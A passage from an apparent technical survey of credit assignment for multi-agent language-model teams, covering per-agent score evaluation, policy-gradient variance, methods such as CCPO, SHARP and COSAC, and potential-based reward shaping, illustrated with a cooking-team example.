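1. **Split the re-runs in half and compute every score twice.** If the halves disagree about the order of the actions, the re-runs can't show whether a critic or a judge has the order right. The full set is more reliable than either half. By a standard formula, if the halves correlate at $r$, two full sets would correlate at about $2r/(1+r)$, so 0.50 becomes 0.67. It is worth computing both an ordinary correlation and a rank correlation. Zhang scored 172 steps twice, with 16 re-runs per action each time, and got 0.74 for the first and 0.33 for the second. A few steps with large effects can raise the ordinary correlation, while the rank correlation also depends on the order of the many steps that hardly matter.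 The evaluator should also report how many cases were tied, because leaving them out makes the scores look more reliable. High agreement doesn't show that scores are correct, since a critic that repeats the same mistake agrees with itself perfectly.

2. **Check whether the scores beat giving every action zero.** If $c$ is an action's score and $a$ its re-run score, the comparison is between $(c-a)^2$ and $a^2$, averaged over actions. All of Moghaddasi's critics lost. The difference between the two errors is $c^2 - 2ca$, which doesn't contain $a^2$, so noise in the re-runs cancels out on average. Scores of +1 and −1 for actions worth +0.1 and −0.1 also fail this test, even though their order is right. An evaluator who needs only the order can first multiply all the scores by one constant, chosen on a separate set of cases. After that correction, the errors of the four main critics were between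 0.99 and 1.04 times those of zero credit, so they were no longer harmful but still told the evaluator almost nothing. (The re-runs were too noisy to be sure of this.)

3. **Find moments when no action matters.** Once the soup is on the customer's table, nothing Ana does can change the result, and any score other than zero is an error. In FLARE, all 20 actions gave the same result in every one of the 16 re-runs in 19 to 47 of each critic's 64 cases, and the critics still gave these actions credit. Most of those cases came late in a fire. An evaluator should use enough re-runs to be reasonably sure that the actions have no effect, because an effect that appears in 17% of re-runs will be absent from all 16 about one time in twenty.

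4. **Compare decisions based on the scores with random ones.** Zhang took 30 failed runs, used a score to choose one step in each, and replaced the action there with the most successful of four alternatives. For two of the scores tested, the success rate was 8.5 points higher than when the agent repeated its original action. That looks like good evidence for the scores until one makes the same kind of replacement at a randomly chosen step. The scores' advantage was then only 3.3 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3, so most of the gain may have come from trying several alternatives and keeping the best.

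## Using the scores to train a team

Agents can also learn from their scores. Most current methods use a *policy gradient*, which makes an action more likely when a high number follows it and less likely when a low one does. The shared reward can serve as that number, so a separate score for each agent is useful only if it works better.

### From a score to an update

One round of training has four steps:

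1. The team attempts the task, and each agent draws its actions at random from its policy.
2. Each agent $i$ receives a number $X_i$, either the shared reward $G$ or a score of its own.
3. The training program computes $\Psi_i = \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s)$. This is the direction in which to move the agent's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, to make the action $a_i$ more likely.
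4. The program moves the parameters a small distance along $\Psi_i X_i$. If $X_i$ is negative, the action becomes less likely.

With $X_i = G$, the average update points in the direction that raises the team's expected reward fastest. Subtracting a baseline $B$ from $G$ leaves that average unchanged, provided $B$ doesn't depend on the agent's own action. This is because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so making one more likely makes the others less likely, and the directions cancel on average:

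$$\mathbb{E}[\Psi_i] = \sum_a \pi_i(a \mid s)\, \frac{\nabla \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\pi_i(a \mid s)} = \nabla \sum_a \pi_i(a \mid s) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The average of $\Psi_i B$ is then 0 too. With-and-without scores and the aristocrat utility both subtract a baseline of this kind, so on average they update an agent in exactly the same direction as the shared reward does. Ben-Gal and Tong conclude that such scores can improve training only by making the updates less noisy.

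The noise can be large. Suppose a third cook, Carla, bakes bread half the time and earns the team 10 points each time she does. Ana puts a tomato on the counter half the time and earns the team 1 point each time she does. If a single parameter controls Ana's choice in the standard way, $\Psi$ is +1/2 when she puts the tomato down and −1/2 when she waits.

| Ana | Carla | Shared reward | Ana's update | Reward minus Carla's points | Ana's update |
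|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| puts it down | bakes | 11 | +5.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| puts it down | rests | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| waits | bakes | 10 | −5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| waits | rests | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both kinds of update average +0.25, but the variance is 13.8 with the shared reward and 0.06 after subtracting Carla's points. The baseline must not depend on Ana's action, because subtracting her own point as well would leave 0 in every row and she would learn nothing.

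### Where the noise comes from

Ben-Gal and Tong split the noise in an agent's update into three parts. Let $\bar g$ be the expected reward given what every agent did, $\beta$ the baseline, $B^\star$ the best possible baseline, and $\zeta$ any remaining random error in the signal. With $\omega_i = \lVert \Psi_i \rVert^2$ and $\bar\omega_i$ for its average in the given situation, the total variance of the update is

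$$\underbrace{\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}\big(\Psi_i(\bar g - B^\star)\big)}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\bar\omega_i(\beta - B^\star)^2\big]}_{\text{baseline mismatch}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\omega_i \zeta^2\big]}_{\text{signal noise}}.$$

The irreducible part remains whatever baseline the program subtracts. It comes from the agent's own random choices.

The mismatch measures how far the baseline is from the best one, which is roughly the expected reward given what the teammates did. The exact version gives more weight to actions that would change the agent's parameters more. For Ana, the best baseline is Carla's points plus 0.5, Ana's average contribution. With that baseline, every update is +0.25, so the irreducible part is 0. Subtracting only Carla's points gives a baseline 0.5 below the best one, and this gap accounts for all of the remaining variance.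 The shared reward has a baseline of 0, which is much further from the best one.

The third part includes luck after everyone has acted, such as a customer walking out, and errors in estimating the score. A separate score usually reduces the mismatch but can increase this third part. For example, a with-and-without score estimated from very few re-runs may be noisier than the shared reward it was meant to improve on.

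Less noise also allows a higher learning rate, the setting that determines how far each update moves the parameters. With a noisy signal, the rate has to stay low because a large step in a random direction can undo what the agent has learned.

### Paying only the agent that was picked

A simpler rule gives the reward only to the agent whose work the team used. In Ben-Gal and Tong's example of a router that sends out agent 1's answer 80% of the time and agent 2's otherwise, this rule, called *winner-take-all*, works out as follows for agent 1:

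| Agent 1's answer | Agent 2's answer | Agent 1's average pay | Its contribution | Reward it takes from agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| right | wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| wrong | right | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

When both agents are right, agent 1 receives a reward of 0.8 although its contribution is 0, since agent 2's answer would have done just as well. In every row, agent 1's reward equals its contribution plus the reward it takes from agent 2.

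Giving an agent too much credit doesn't necessarily train it badly. If the router always uses an 80%/20% split, nothing agent 1 writes can change how much of agent 2's credit it receives. That amount then works like any other baseline, and the average update is correct.

The rule becomes biased when the router reads the answers. Suppose agent 2 is right 90% of the time, and agent 1 can write in a plain or a confident style. Agent 1's plain answers are right 60% of the time, and the router picks them half the time. Its confident answers are right only 50% of the time, but the router picks them 80% of the time. Switching to the confident style raises agent 1's average reward from 0.30 to 0.40 but lowers agent 2's by 0.27, so the team's success rate falls from 75% to 58%. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that the bias in the update always comes from this loss to the other agents.

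They also trained agents in eight small simulated routing systems where they could calculate every reward exactly. With one common training algorithm, winner-take-all achieved 85% of the possible improvement on average, compared with 99% for the shared reward, and it finished below the shared reward in all eight systems.

### Three agents and nine

Ben-Gal and Tong then trained copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight language model, on grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. Each agent was one copy with its own trainable add-on weights. A router picked one answer, and the program graded only that one. In the main experiments, every signal already had the average from the team's other attempts at the same problem subtracted, so a separate score had to improve on that baseline.

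They wanted to use the removal contribution as the score, which requires knowing what the unpicked answers would have earned. Their first estimate predicted those rewards and corrected the prediction for whichever answer the router picked. To make up for how rarely the router picks some answers, the estimate divided each correction by the probability of that pick. A trained router can give an answer a probability of only 1%, in which case the correction is multiplied by 100.

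This made the estimate far noisier than the exact contribution. After training, the estimate had 15.4 times the noise of the shared reward, while the exact contribution had 0.48 times. A modified signal dropped the division and predicted whether an answer was right from how many other answers to the problem gave the same number. Averaged over early and late training, it had 0.73 times the noise of the shared reward.

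That reduction did not help three agents learn. Over seven matched runs, accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points with the shared reward, 3.4 with the first estimate and 3.3 with the quieter signal, differences well within chance. After five runs, the quieter signal appeared to beat the first estimate by 2.9 points (p = 0.007). But in one of the two planned additional runs, an agent using the quieter signal fell from 54% accuracy to 22%, and the lead disappeared when all seven runs were included. An earlier three-agent experiment with a different form of update also showed no detectable difference.

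Teams of nine agents gave a different result. Each team had three untrained agents and two groups of three identical copies. The copies within a group started with the same weights and faced the same problems, picks and rewards, but one learned from the shared reward, one from winner-take-all and one from a removal estimate, so the comparison isolates the credit signal unusually well. The router picked at random, so each answer had a one-in-nine chance of being picked and the division of work could not become increasingly uneven. The table gives the average gain in accuracy, in percentage points, at the three learning rates that Ben-Gal and Tong chose in advance.

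| Learning rate | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | Removal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 |
| $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 |
| $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 |

Copies trained on the removal estimate beat copies trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons (p = 0.000075). At the highest of these rates, 4 of the 10 copies trained on the shared reward ended more than five points below where they started, while none of those trained on the removal estimate did. The removal estimate led by 20 points at that rate, but by only 5.5 points (95% interval 0.1 to 20.0) when each signal was used at its own best rate.

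Random picking is close to the worst case for the shared reward, because eight times out of nine an agent's reward depends on another agent's answer. Random picking also removes the bias of winner-take-all, which needs no estimate and did nearly as well as the removal estimate. The removal estimate beat winner-take-all in 21 of 30 comparisons, which could be chance (p = 0.071). A real router would try to pick the best answer, and nobody has shown that the nine-agent gain would hold with such a router.

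### CCPO: the team without its Thinker

Many language-model teams work in sequence instead of competing. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* presents CCPO, a method for a team of two in which a Thinker writes out its reasoning and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the reward for that answer minus the reward when the Solver answers alone. CCPO scores the Thinker's whole part in the run, which here is a single message.

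Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so its score combines how well the team did with how well the Solver did alone. The team's result gets more weight if the Thinker has been useful in the past.

The models trained on 7,500 competition math problems. The table gives their accuracy on the 500 problems of MATH500, and that of the CCPO-trained Solver working alone.

| Model | Shared reward | CCPO | CCPO's Solver alone |
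|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8% | 53.4% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4% | 77.6% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0% | 79.4% | |

The gains are 5 to 11 problems, and each method was trained only once. Across all the math tests with this training algorithm, CCPO won 13 of 18 comparisons. With a second algorithm, it won 7, lost 5 and tied 3. One of those losses was on MATH500, where Olmo3-7B scored 84.4% with CCPO and 87.0% with the shared reward.

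The last column of the table shows that, for two of the models, CCPO's Solver working alone did slightly better than the whole team trained on the shared reward. Much of the gain for these two models may therefore come from the Solver getting better at math rather than from better credit for the Thinker. Perhaps the Solver improved because its score also depended on how it did alone.

### SHARP: the team without one worker

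SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), trains a planner that sends subtasks to workers, which search the web or run code. The same model, Qwen3-8B in the main tests, plays every role. To score a worker, SHARP hides everything it returned and checks whether the team still gets the answer right. The worker's credit is the difference between the team's results with and without that output, so SHARP also scores the worker's whole contribution, which may include several searches.

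In one example, a worker looked up a historical population share and found the right answer, 92%. Without the worker, the planner guessed 85% from memory, so the worker gets a credit of 1. Another question asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that formal parties didn't exist yet. Without that report, the planner leaned toward the Democratic-Republicans, and the paper lists the worker as harmful, presumably because the answer key names that party. Because credit is calculated by dividing up the reward, any error in the reward carries over into the credit.

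The paper calls the credit Shapley-based, but it is computed by removing only one worker at a time, so two workers who find the same fact would each get 0. During training, each worker's total reward is 0.9 times the shared reward, plus 0.9 times its credit, plus 0.1 times a score for valid tool calls. Apart from the tool score, this equals 1.8 times the difference between the shared reward and half of what the team would have earned without the worker. The usual with-and-without comparison subtracts the full amount.

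The planner instead receives a bonus based on the average of its workers' positive credits. That average depends on how the planner divides the work, so unlike a baseline, it can change the direction of training. For instance, a planner that answers correctly from memory gets no bonus, which may encourage it to delegate more than it needs to.

SHARP was trained on 5,975 questions from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. It averaged 32.56% on four benchmarks, compared with 30.81% for MATPO, the best multi-agent baseline, which uses a shared reward. The paper's headline improvement of 14.05% over multi-agent systems is an average over several baselines with different designs, one of them untrained. The improvement over MATPO alone is 5.7%.

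On MuSiQue, accuracy was 47.00% without credit, 47.60% with credit for the planner only, 48.00% with credit for the workers only, and 50.76% with credit for both. The test has 200 questions, so the gain from crediting both is between seven and eight questions, about equal to the sampling error on one score. MATPO also scored 47.00%. If both 47.00% figures come from the same run, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of credit from that of the tool score.

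Computing the credits raised the time for each training batch from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 9% fewer tokens per question. Even then, only 13% of worker calls had positive credit and 4% had negative credit. The rest made no difference to whether the answer was right.

### COSAC: a message against the agent's usual one

*COSAC* scores a single action. Its agents work in a fixed order and each acts once, so the method compares an agent's message with the messages it might have written at that point, instead of with its absence. It estimates the comparison without re-grading anything, in three steps:

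1. Sort each agent's outputs into a few kinds, such as the answer choices A to D.
2. Use the rewards from a batch of runs to estimate how much each kind is worth, by a form of linear regression.
3. Have the later agents continue from the actual message and from alternative ones, and predict the reward each time.

Suppose the second agent answers B, and the regression's estimate for B is 0.1 higher than for that agent's average answer. Suppose also that seeing B raises the third agent's chance of answering B from 0.5 to 0.8, and that the third agent's B is worth 0.4 more than the alternatives. If nobody else acts, the second agent's score is $0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.22$.

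The simple version assumes that the agents' contributions can be added together, which fails whenever a result depends on a combination of actions, as with the gas valve and the lighter. In a two-agent game that rewarded only combinations, the simple version had a regret (reward lost during training, scaled) of 0.144, worse than the 0.104 for MAGRPO, a shared-reward method. Adding a term for each pair of actions lowered it to 0.084. The number of these terms grows quickly with team size.

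In simulated tasks with a known reward function, the advantage of separate scores depended on the number of agents:

| Agents | MAGRPO's regret | COSAC's regret |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.116 | 0.115 |
| 6 | 0.119 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.102 |

The same test ranked C3, the method that re-runs conversations from the middle, far behind both, although C3 beat MAGRPO in the C3 paper's experiments. The two comparisons measured the budget differently, which explains part of the disagreement. This test gave every method the same number of reward evaluations, and C3 uses many of them on re-runs. The C3 paper measured the budget in tokens.

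The language-model tests were small. Four copies of Qwen3-0.6B answered ten science questions, chosen because the agents disagreed at first and had room to improve. When the reward required the team to agree on the right answer, the average reward over training was 0.721 with COSAC and 0.663 with MAGRPO. When each agent earned reward for its own correct answer, the average was 0.757 with COSAC and 0.738 with MAGRPO, although MAGRPO's reward was slightly higher at the end of training.

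In the second test, a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer, all based on Qwen3-1.7B, wrote short Python programs. COSAC reduced regret by 61% over ten tasks with three runs each (p = 0.051). It won four of the tasks, tied two and lost four. One of the wins produced 81% of the gain, and without that task the reduction was 24%. In 22 of the 30 pairs of runs, both methods ended with the same reward, so COSAC mostly helped teams learn faster rather than reach a higher final reward.

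COSAC needs no extra grading, but the later agents have to write each continuation. With four continuations per agent, that can mean generating several times as much text as the original run.

None of these three methods divides an agent's credit among its messages. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, but report no experiments. A judge labels each message +1, 0 or −1 according to whether it furthered the agent's overall effect. The method then splits the agent's Shapley value equally among the messages with nonzero labels, applying the sign of each message's label to its share. They state that the shares add up to the agent's credit, but this fails when the labels have mixed signs. For example, if an agent's credit is 0.6 and its three messages are labeled +1, +1 and −1, the messages receive 0.2, 0.2 and −0.2, which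 add up to 0.2.

### When separate scores repay their cost

Evidence for teams is limited. Zhang's survey of credit assignment counted 56 core methods for language models up to July 2026, and only four were for multi-agent systems. The nine-agent test, COSAC's simulated tasks and FLARE's matched training of eight fire crews come closest to changing only the credit signal. In all three, larger teams did better with separate scores. With two to four agents, the results range from a slight loss to a modest gain, and C3's lead with two agents shrank to about a point when the models could write longer responses.

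Before training starts, the developer can measure noise to help decide whether to use the separate score. The developer computes the updates from the shared reward and from the separate score on the same runs, then compares their average squared size. Averaging over $c$ times as many runs divides the variance by $c$. A score that makes each batch $c$ times as expensive therefore has to reduce the variance below $1/c$ of the shared reward's, or the money is better spent on more runs.

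For one group of agents in Ben-Gal and Tong's test, the removal estimate had 0.41 times the noise of the shared reward with three agents, 0.15 times with six and 0.09 times with nine, all before training. At 0.09, the score would be worth using even if each batch took eleven times as long. The less noisy signal in the three-agent training had 0.73 times the noise, which would justify batches only 1.4 times as long. SHARP roughly doubles the time per batch, so it would have to halve the noise, and its paper doesn't measure whether it does.

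The measurement should use the same form of update as training. GRPO divides each score by the spread of the scores for the same problem. This scaling made Ben-Gal and Tong's quieter signal 1.92 times as noisy as the shared reward. A likely reason is that four equally good answers get identical shared rewards and so produce no update, while their separate scores still differ slightly, and dividing by a tiny spread magnifies those differences. CCPO and SHARP both use this kind of scaling.

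The shared reward minus the average reward of other attempts at the same problem is a sensible default for teams of two to four agents whose runs take little compute. Separate scores are worth testing when a team has eight or more agents, when most of the variation in the reward comes from teammates, or when the developer can compute the scores from existing runs. That test should tune the learning rate separately for the shared reward and give both methods the same total budget.

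## Deciding whether progress can stand in for utility

Scores based on the team's result usually require extra runs or extra model calls. A progress score often requires fewer, which is a reason to report it, or train on it, in place of the result. Sun and colleagues encourage this substitution when they write that ITES measures the "marginal utility" of an action. In economics, marginal utility is the extra benefit from one more unit of something, so the phrase suggests that an action's ITES measures how much better off the action makes the team.

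In Collab-Overcooked, the team is better off once it delivers a dish in time. If only benefits received count, Bob's delivery of the baked pumpkin soup is the only one of the sixteen actions with any value, yet ITES gives it 0.062, the lowest score of all. If a better chance of delivering also counts as a benefit, an action's value depends on how much time is left and how good the partner is. The ITES formula includes neither factor and measures the marginal change in how well a cook has followed a plan.

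### What the scores add up to

Adding up the before-and-after scores for a whole run gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[P(s_{t+1}) - P(s_t)\big] = P(s_T) - P(s_0),$$

because every value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The total is the final progress minus the initial progress, whatever route the team took. In the same way, a cook's ITES scores add up to the cook's final TES, which starts at 0.

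The total therefore equals the team's utility only if the final progress equals that utility. If Ana and Ben deliver the soup, progress and utility are both 1, but if the kitchen closes after they cook the soup and before they deliver it, progress is 5/6 and utility is 0.

Collab-Overcooked shows how far apart the two can be. Its measure of a team's final progress, Progress Completeness, is the average of the cooks' final scores:

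$$\text{PC} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{TES}(h_k).$$

If Alice does her whole part perfectly and Bob does nothing, the team gets 50% and the customer gets nothing. Three of the models that Sun and colleagues tested had these results on level 4 dishes, which need two ingredients:

| Model | Progress | Dishes delivered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.0% | 22% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 45.0% | 6.2% |
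| GPT-4o | 44.4% | 34% |

Ranking the three models by progress puts GPT-4o last, although it delivered more than five times as many dishes as Llama.

The averages don't show that the two models failed in different ways. A successful run can't have more than 100% progress, so Llama's failed runs must have averaged at least 41%. If GPT-4o's successful runs averaged 80% to 90%, its failed runs averaged only 21% to 26%. GPT-4o seems to have either finished or gone wrong early, while Llama typically did a good part of the work without finishing.

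Progress is more useful when the models can't be separated by success. At level 5, seven of the ten models compared delivered nothing, but their progress ranged from 5.6% to 29.8%. Those figures show which models followed the plan further, but not which of them is closest to delivering a dish.

### A step back that pays off

Even if final progress equals utility, a step that leads to a better outcome can score lower than one that leads to a worse outcome. Suppose the burner is blocked, and the progress measure subtracts 0.1 while the stove is in pieces. If Ben takes the stove apart, he scores −0.1 for that step, then +1.1 for repairing it and finishing the soup. If he instead warms the soup over a candle, he scores +0.3 because the soup is warmer, even though a candle can't cook it.

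The repair scores 1.0 in total and the candle 0.3, but the candle scores higher on the first steps. An evaluator who treats every negative score as a mistake would mark down the repair, which is the only plan that works.

A learner that counts later scores can avoid this error, but only if it is good enough at the later step. Suppose Ben manages the repair with probability $q$ and otherwise leaves the stove in pieces. Taking the stove apart then leads to an average total of $-0.1 + 1.1q$, which exceeds the candle's 0.3 only if $q$ is above about 0.36. A beginner who succeeds one time in five would learn to use the candle. If he were trained on delivered soup instead, he would attempt the repair however small his chance of success, because the candle never produces soup.

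### Adding progress to the real reward

A training program doesn't have to choose between progress and the real reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add progress without changing which policies are best. They start with a potential function $\Phi(s)$, which can be any function of the situation, including a progress measure. At each step, the agent receives the real reward plus

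$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which the learner multiplies rewards for each step it has to wait for them.

The discounted bonuses also cancel when added up:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero at the end, the total bonus is $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every run from the same starting point, so it can't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other form of bonus may make a worse policy look best.

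In Ana and Ben's kitchen, with the share of recipe steps as the potential and no discounting, the payments are:

| Event | Real reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| each of the first five recipe steps | 0 | +1/6 | +1/6 |
| the soup goes out | 1 | −5/6 | +1/6 |
| or the kitchen closes first | 0 | −5/6 | −5/6 |

The team receives the 5/6 bonus in advance and loses it when the evening ends, so a delivered soup is worth 1 in total and an undelivered one is worth 0.

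A bonus that rewards gains in progress without penalizing losses can be exploited. If Ana received 1/6 each time she put a tomato on the counter and lost nothing for taking it back, she could earn more by moving one tomato back and forth than by making soup. A plain difference in progress, like ITES, still allows a small version of this exploit if the learner discounts future rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, she gains 1/6 for putting the tomato down and loses only 0.9 × 1/6 for picking it up a step later, a net gain of 1/60. The factor $\gamma$ in the formula removes this gain.

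### Why the potential has to end at zero

TES doesn't return to zero when a game ends, so adding ITES to the real reward also rewards teams for the progress they have made when they fail. Suppose a team can choose between a plan that succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise fails with no progress, and one that succeeds 50% of the time and otherwise fails at 80% progress.

| | First plan | Second plan |
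|---|---|---|
| real reward | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| real reward plus final progress | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| real reward plus a potential that ends at zero | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Counting the final progress in the score makes the worse plan look better. Setting the potential to zero whenever an episode ends, including by timeout, fixes this.

TES also depends on a cook's past actions, but this is less of a problem because the bonuses cancel as long as the value after one step is also the value before the next. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko extended the guarantee to potentials that change over time.

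Replacing the real reward with the bonus loses the guarantee. If the potential ends at zero, every run receives the same total bonus, so the team has nothing to learn from it. Otherwise, the team learns to maximize final progress, which has all the problems of level 4.

Abboud and Gal (2026) prove in *ARMS* that replacing the real reward leaves each agent's best policies unchanged if the new reward puts all possible runs in the same order, including ties. A recipe count doesn't meet this condition because it ranks a soup abandoned at step 5 above one abandoned at step 1, while the real reward is the same for both.

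The proof also assumes that actions have no random effects. When they do, a progress measure can rank outcomes correctly but plans incorrectly. Suppose a plain soup is worth 1 and a soup with bread is worth 3, and the progress measure gives them 0.5 and 0.6. A plan with an even chance of soup with bread or nothing is worth 1.5 on average, more than a certain plain soup, but its average progress is 0.3, less than the plain soup's 0.5.

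### What a safe bonus can teach

The guarantee also limits what the bonus can do in the policy-gradient methods that train most language models. From any moment $t$ onward, the future bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$, whatever the agent does next. If the training program credits each action with all the reward that follows it, the bonus acts as another baseline, which can make the updates less noisy but doesn't change their average direction. With GRPO, which compares whole runs at the same problem, the bonus cancels completely.

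Potential-based shaping helps more when an agent learns by updating estimates of how good each action is. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) showed in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that the shaping bonus has the same effect as starting those estimates at the potential instead of zero, for teams as well as single agents. The agent first tries the actions that score highest on the progress measure, and experience gradually corrects the estimates.

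### Several agents, several places to stop

In a team, the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, so the usual goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko proved that potential-based bonuses leave these equilibria unchanged, whether one agent receives a bonus or all of them do. If the other agents' policies are fixed, the bonus changes an agent's total reward by the same amount whichever policy it follows, so its best responses stay the same.

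In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) proved the same result in a different way. They also proved the converse, that a bonus of any other form can change the equilibria of some game.

A game can have good and bad equilibria, and the proofs don't determine which one a team will reach. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with a small game for two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe option worth 9 and a gamble. If it gambles, each agent picks a or b, and they get 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. Matching is the best equilibrium, but the safe option is one too, because an agent that expects a mismatch is right to avoid the gamble. They trained the agents 100 times with each kind of bonus:

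| Bonus | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| none | to match, in 72% of cases |
| potential that favors matching | to match, in 100% of cases |
| potential that favors a mismatch | to take the safe option |
| bonus that isn't a change in potential | to mismatch |

The potential that favored a mismatch made the gamble look bad early on, and the agents settled on the safe option after about 10,000 rounds. It couldn't make them settle on mismatching, because mismatching isn't an equilibrium. In the last row, the agents received 10 for entering the gamble and 30 for reaching a mismatch. This made a mismatch worth 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, compared with 20 for a match, so the bonus had changed the game itself.

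*Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Devlin and Kudenko, comes closest to training on TES. Two agents had to collect six flags from a set of rooms and then reach an exit. An agent's potential was the number of the step it had reached in a plan written in advance, multiplied by a constant. The potential was set to zero at the end. An agent that left its plan kept the potential of the last step it had reached, so it lost nothing by exploring.

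All the teams with a bonus did better than the team without one. Agents whose plans divided the flags between them consistently learned to collect all six. When each agent had a plan for collecting every flag alone, the first agent typically walked straight to the exit and left all the flags to the second, so the task took longer. Both bonuses were of the safe kind, so the difference came from the plans. A team that trains on progress along a reference plan needs one plan for the whole team.

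In *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a pretrained model to compute the potential in simulated football. The model compares a picture of the match with a written instruction, such as one asking for cooperative attacking play, and scores how closely the two agree. They kept the real reward and set the potential to zero at the last step. They report more wins and play that looks more sensible to people.

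These results are in tension with the cited guarantee that a potential can't change which policies are best. If that guarantee holds, a potential can't make a team prefer attractive football to ugly football that wins more often. It can only influence which of several equilibria the team reaches, or how far it gets before training stops. That may be enough in a game as hard as football, but developers who care about how the team plays should include style of play in the real reward.

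### If the progress measure were perfect

One might hope that a better progress measure would solve these problems. Suppose the measure is perfect, in the sense that $P(s) = V^*(s)$, the team's chance of success from state $s$ if everyone plays as well as possible from then on. Let $Q^*(s, a)$ be that chance if the next action is $a$. The value of a state is the value of its best action, so

$$V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s, a).$$

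On average, the before-and-after score of an action is therefore

$$Q^*(s, a) - V^*(s) \le 0,$$

with equality only for the best actions. The best possible action scores 0 and nothing scores above 0, except by luck. Sun and colleagues take a score of zero or below to mean that an action failed to advance the task. With a perfect measure, that rule would reject every action of a perfect team, apart from lucky ones.

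Lu, Schwartz and Givigi show that, after reward shaping, a state's value is its original value minus its potential. If the potential equals the original value, every state's value becomes 0, and good play only keeps it at 0.

This is excellent for training because the action with the best immediate score is also the best in the long run, so the agent no longer has to look ahead. When Ben faces the blocked burner, taking the stove apart scores 0 if he can be sure of repairing it. Using the candle scores −1 if that uses up his only chance to cook the soup.

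Scoring actions by how much they change the team's chance of success works badly for finding wasted steps. In the kitchen that closes after round 8, the soup needs five rounds, so the team can lose three rounds and still finish. The chance of success therefore stays at 1 whether Ana takes a tomato in round 1 or waits. Both actions score 0, so the score doesn't distinguish the useful action from the wasted one.

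A penalty for each round makes progress and utility differ again. Suppose the kitchen never closes, a delivered soup is worth 1, and every round subtracts 0.05. When the soup is $d$ rounds from delivery, the team can still achieve at most $1 - 0.05d$. The table shows how that value changes over a round in which only one cook has anything useful to do. In the last row, Ben throws away the chopped tomato in round 4 and Ana has no spare.

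| Action | Closes after round 8, no cost | Cost of 0.05 per round | Same, minus the cost of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana takes a tomato | 0 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Ana waits | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Ben bins the chopped tomato | −1 | −0.15 | −0.20 |

Taking the tomato now scores 0.05 more than waiting, whether or not the score includes the penalty for the round itself. Throwing the tomato away scores lower than waiting because it increases the number of remaining rounds from two to five.

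The penalty per round also changes the team's objective. At 0.05 per round, the best policy would give up almost five percentage points of success to finish one round sooner. Above 0.20 per round, the total penalty for a five-round soup exceeds the soup's value, so the best policy is not to start cooking. An evaluator who only wants to separate useful steps from wasted ones can use a very small penalty, provided the estimates of success are accurate enough to detect its effect.

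### Progress as judged by another model

In 2024, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, used progress to train single language models on math problems, where earlier step-by-step rewards had improved results by only 1% to 2%. They measure progress with a second model, the prover. A step's progress is the change in the prover's chance of finishing the solution correctly. A trained model called a process advantage verifier predicts that change, and the step's score is

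$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s, a),$$

where $Q^{\pi}$ is the chance that the model in training, $\pi$, succeeds after the step, $A^{\mu}$ is the prover's progress and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

The choice of prover matters a great deal. If the model in training is its own prover, the average update is in the same direction as with the outcome reward alone. A very weak prover fails from almost any starting point and a very strong one succeeds, so almost no step changes the chances of either.

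Setlur and colleagues could vary a prover's strength by giving it several attempts and counting a success if any of them was right. A prover that succeeds with probability $p$ in one attempt succeeds with probability $1 - (1-p)^K$ in $K$ attempts. Take one step after which a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time, and a better step after which it succeeds 30% of the time:

| Attempts | After the worse step | After the better step | Difference |
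|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

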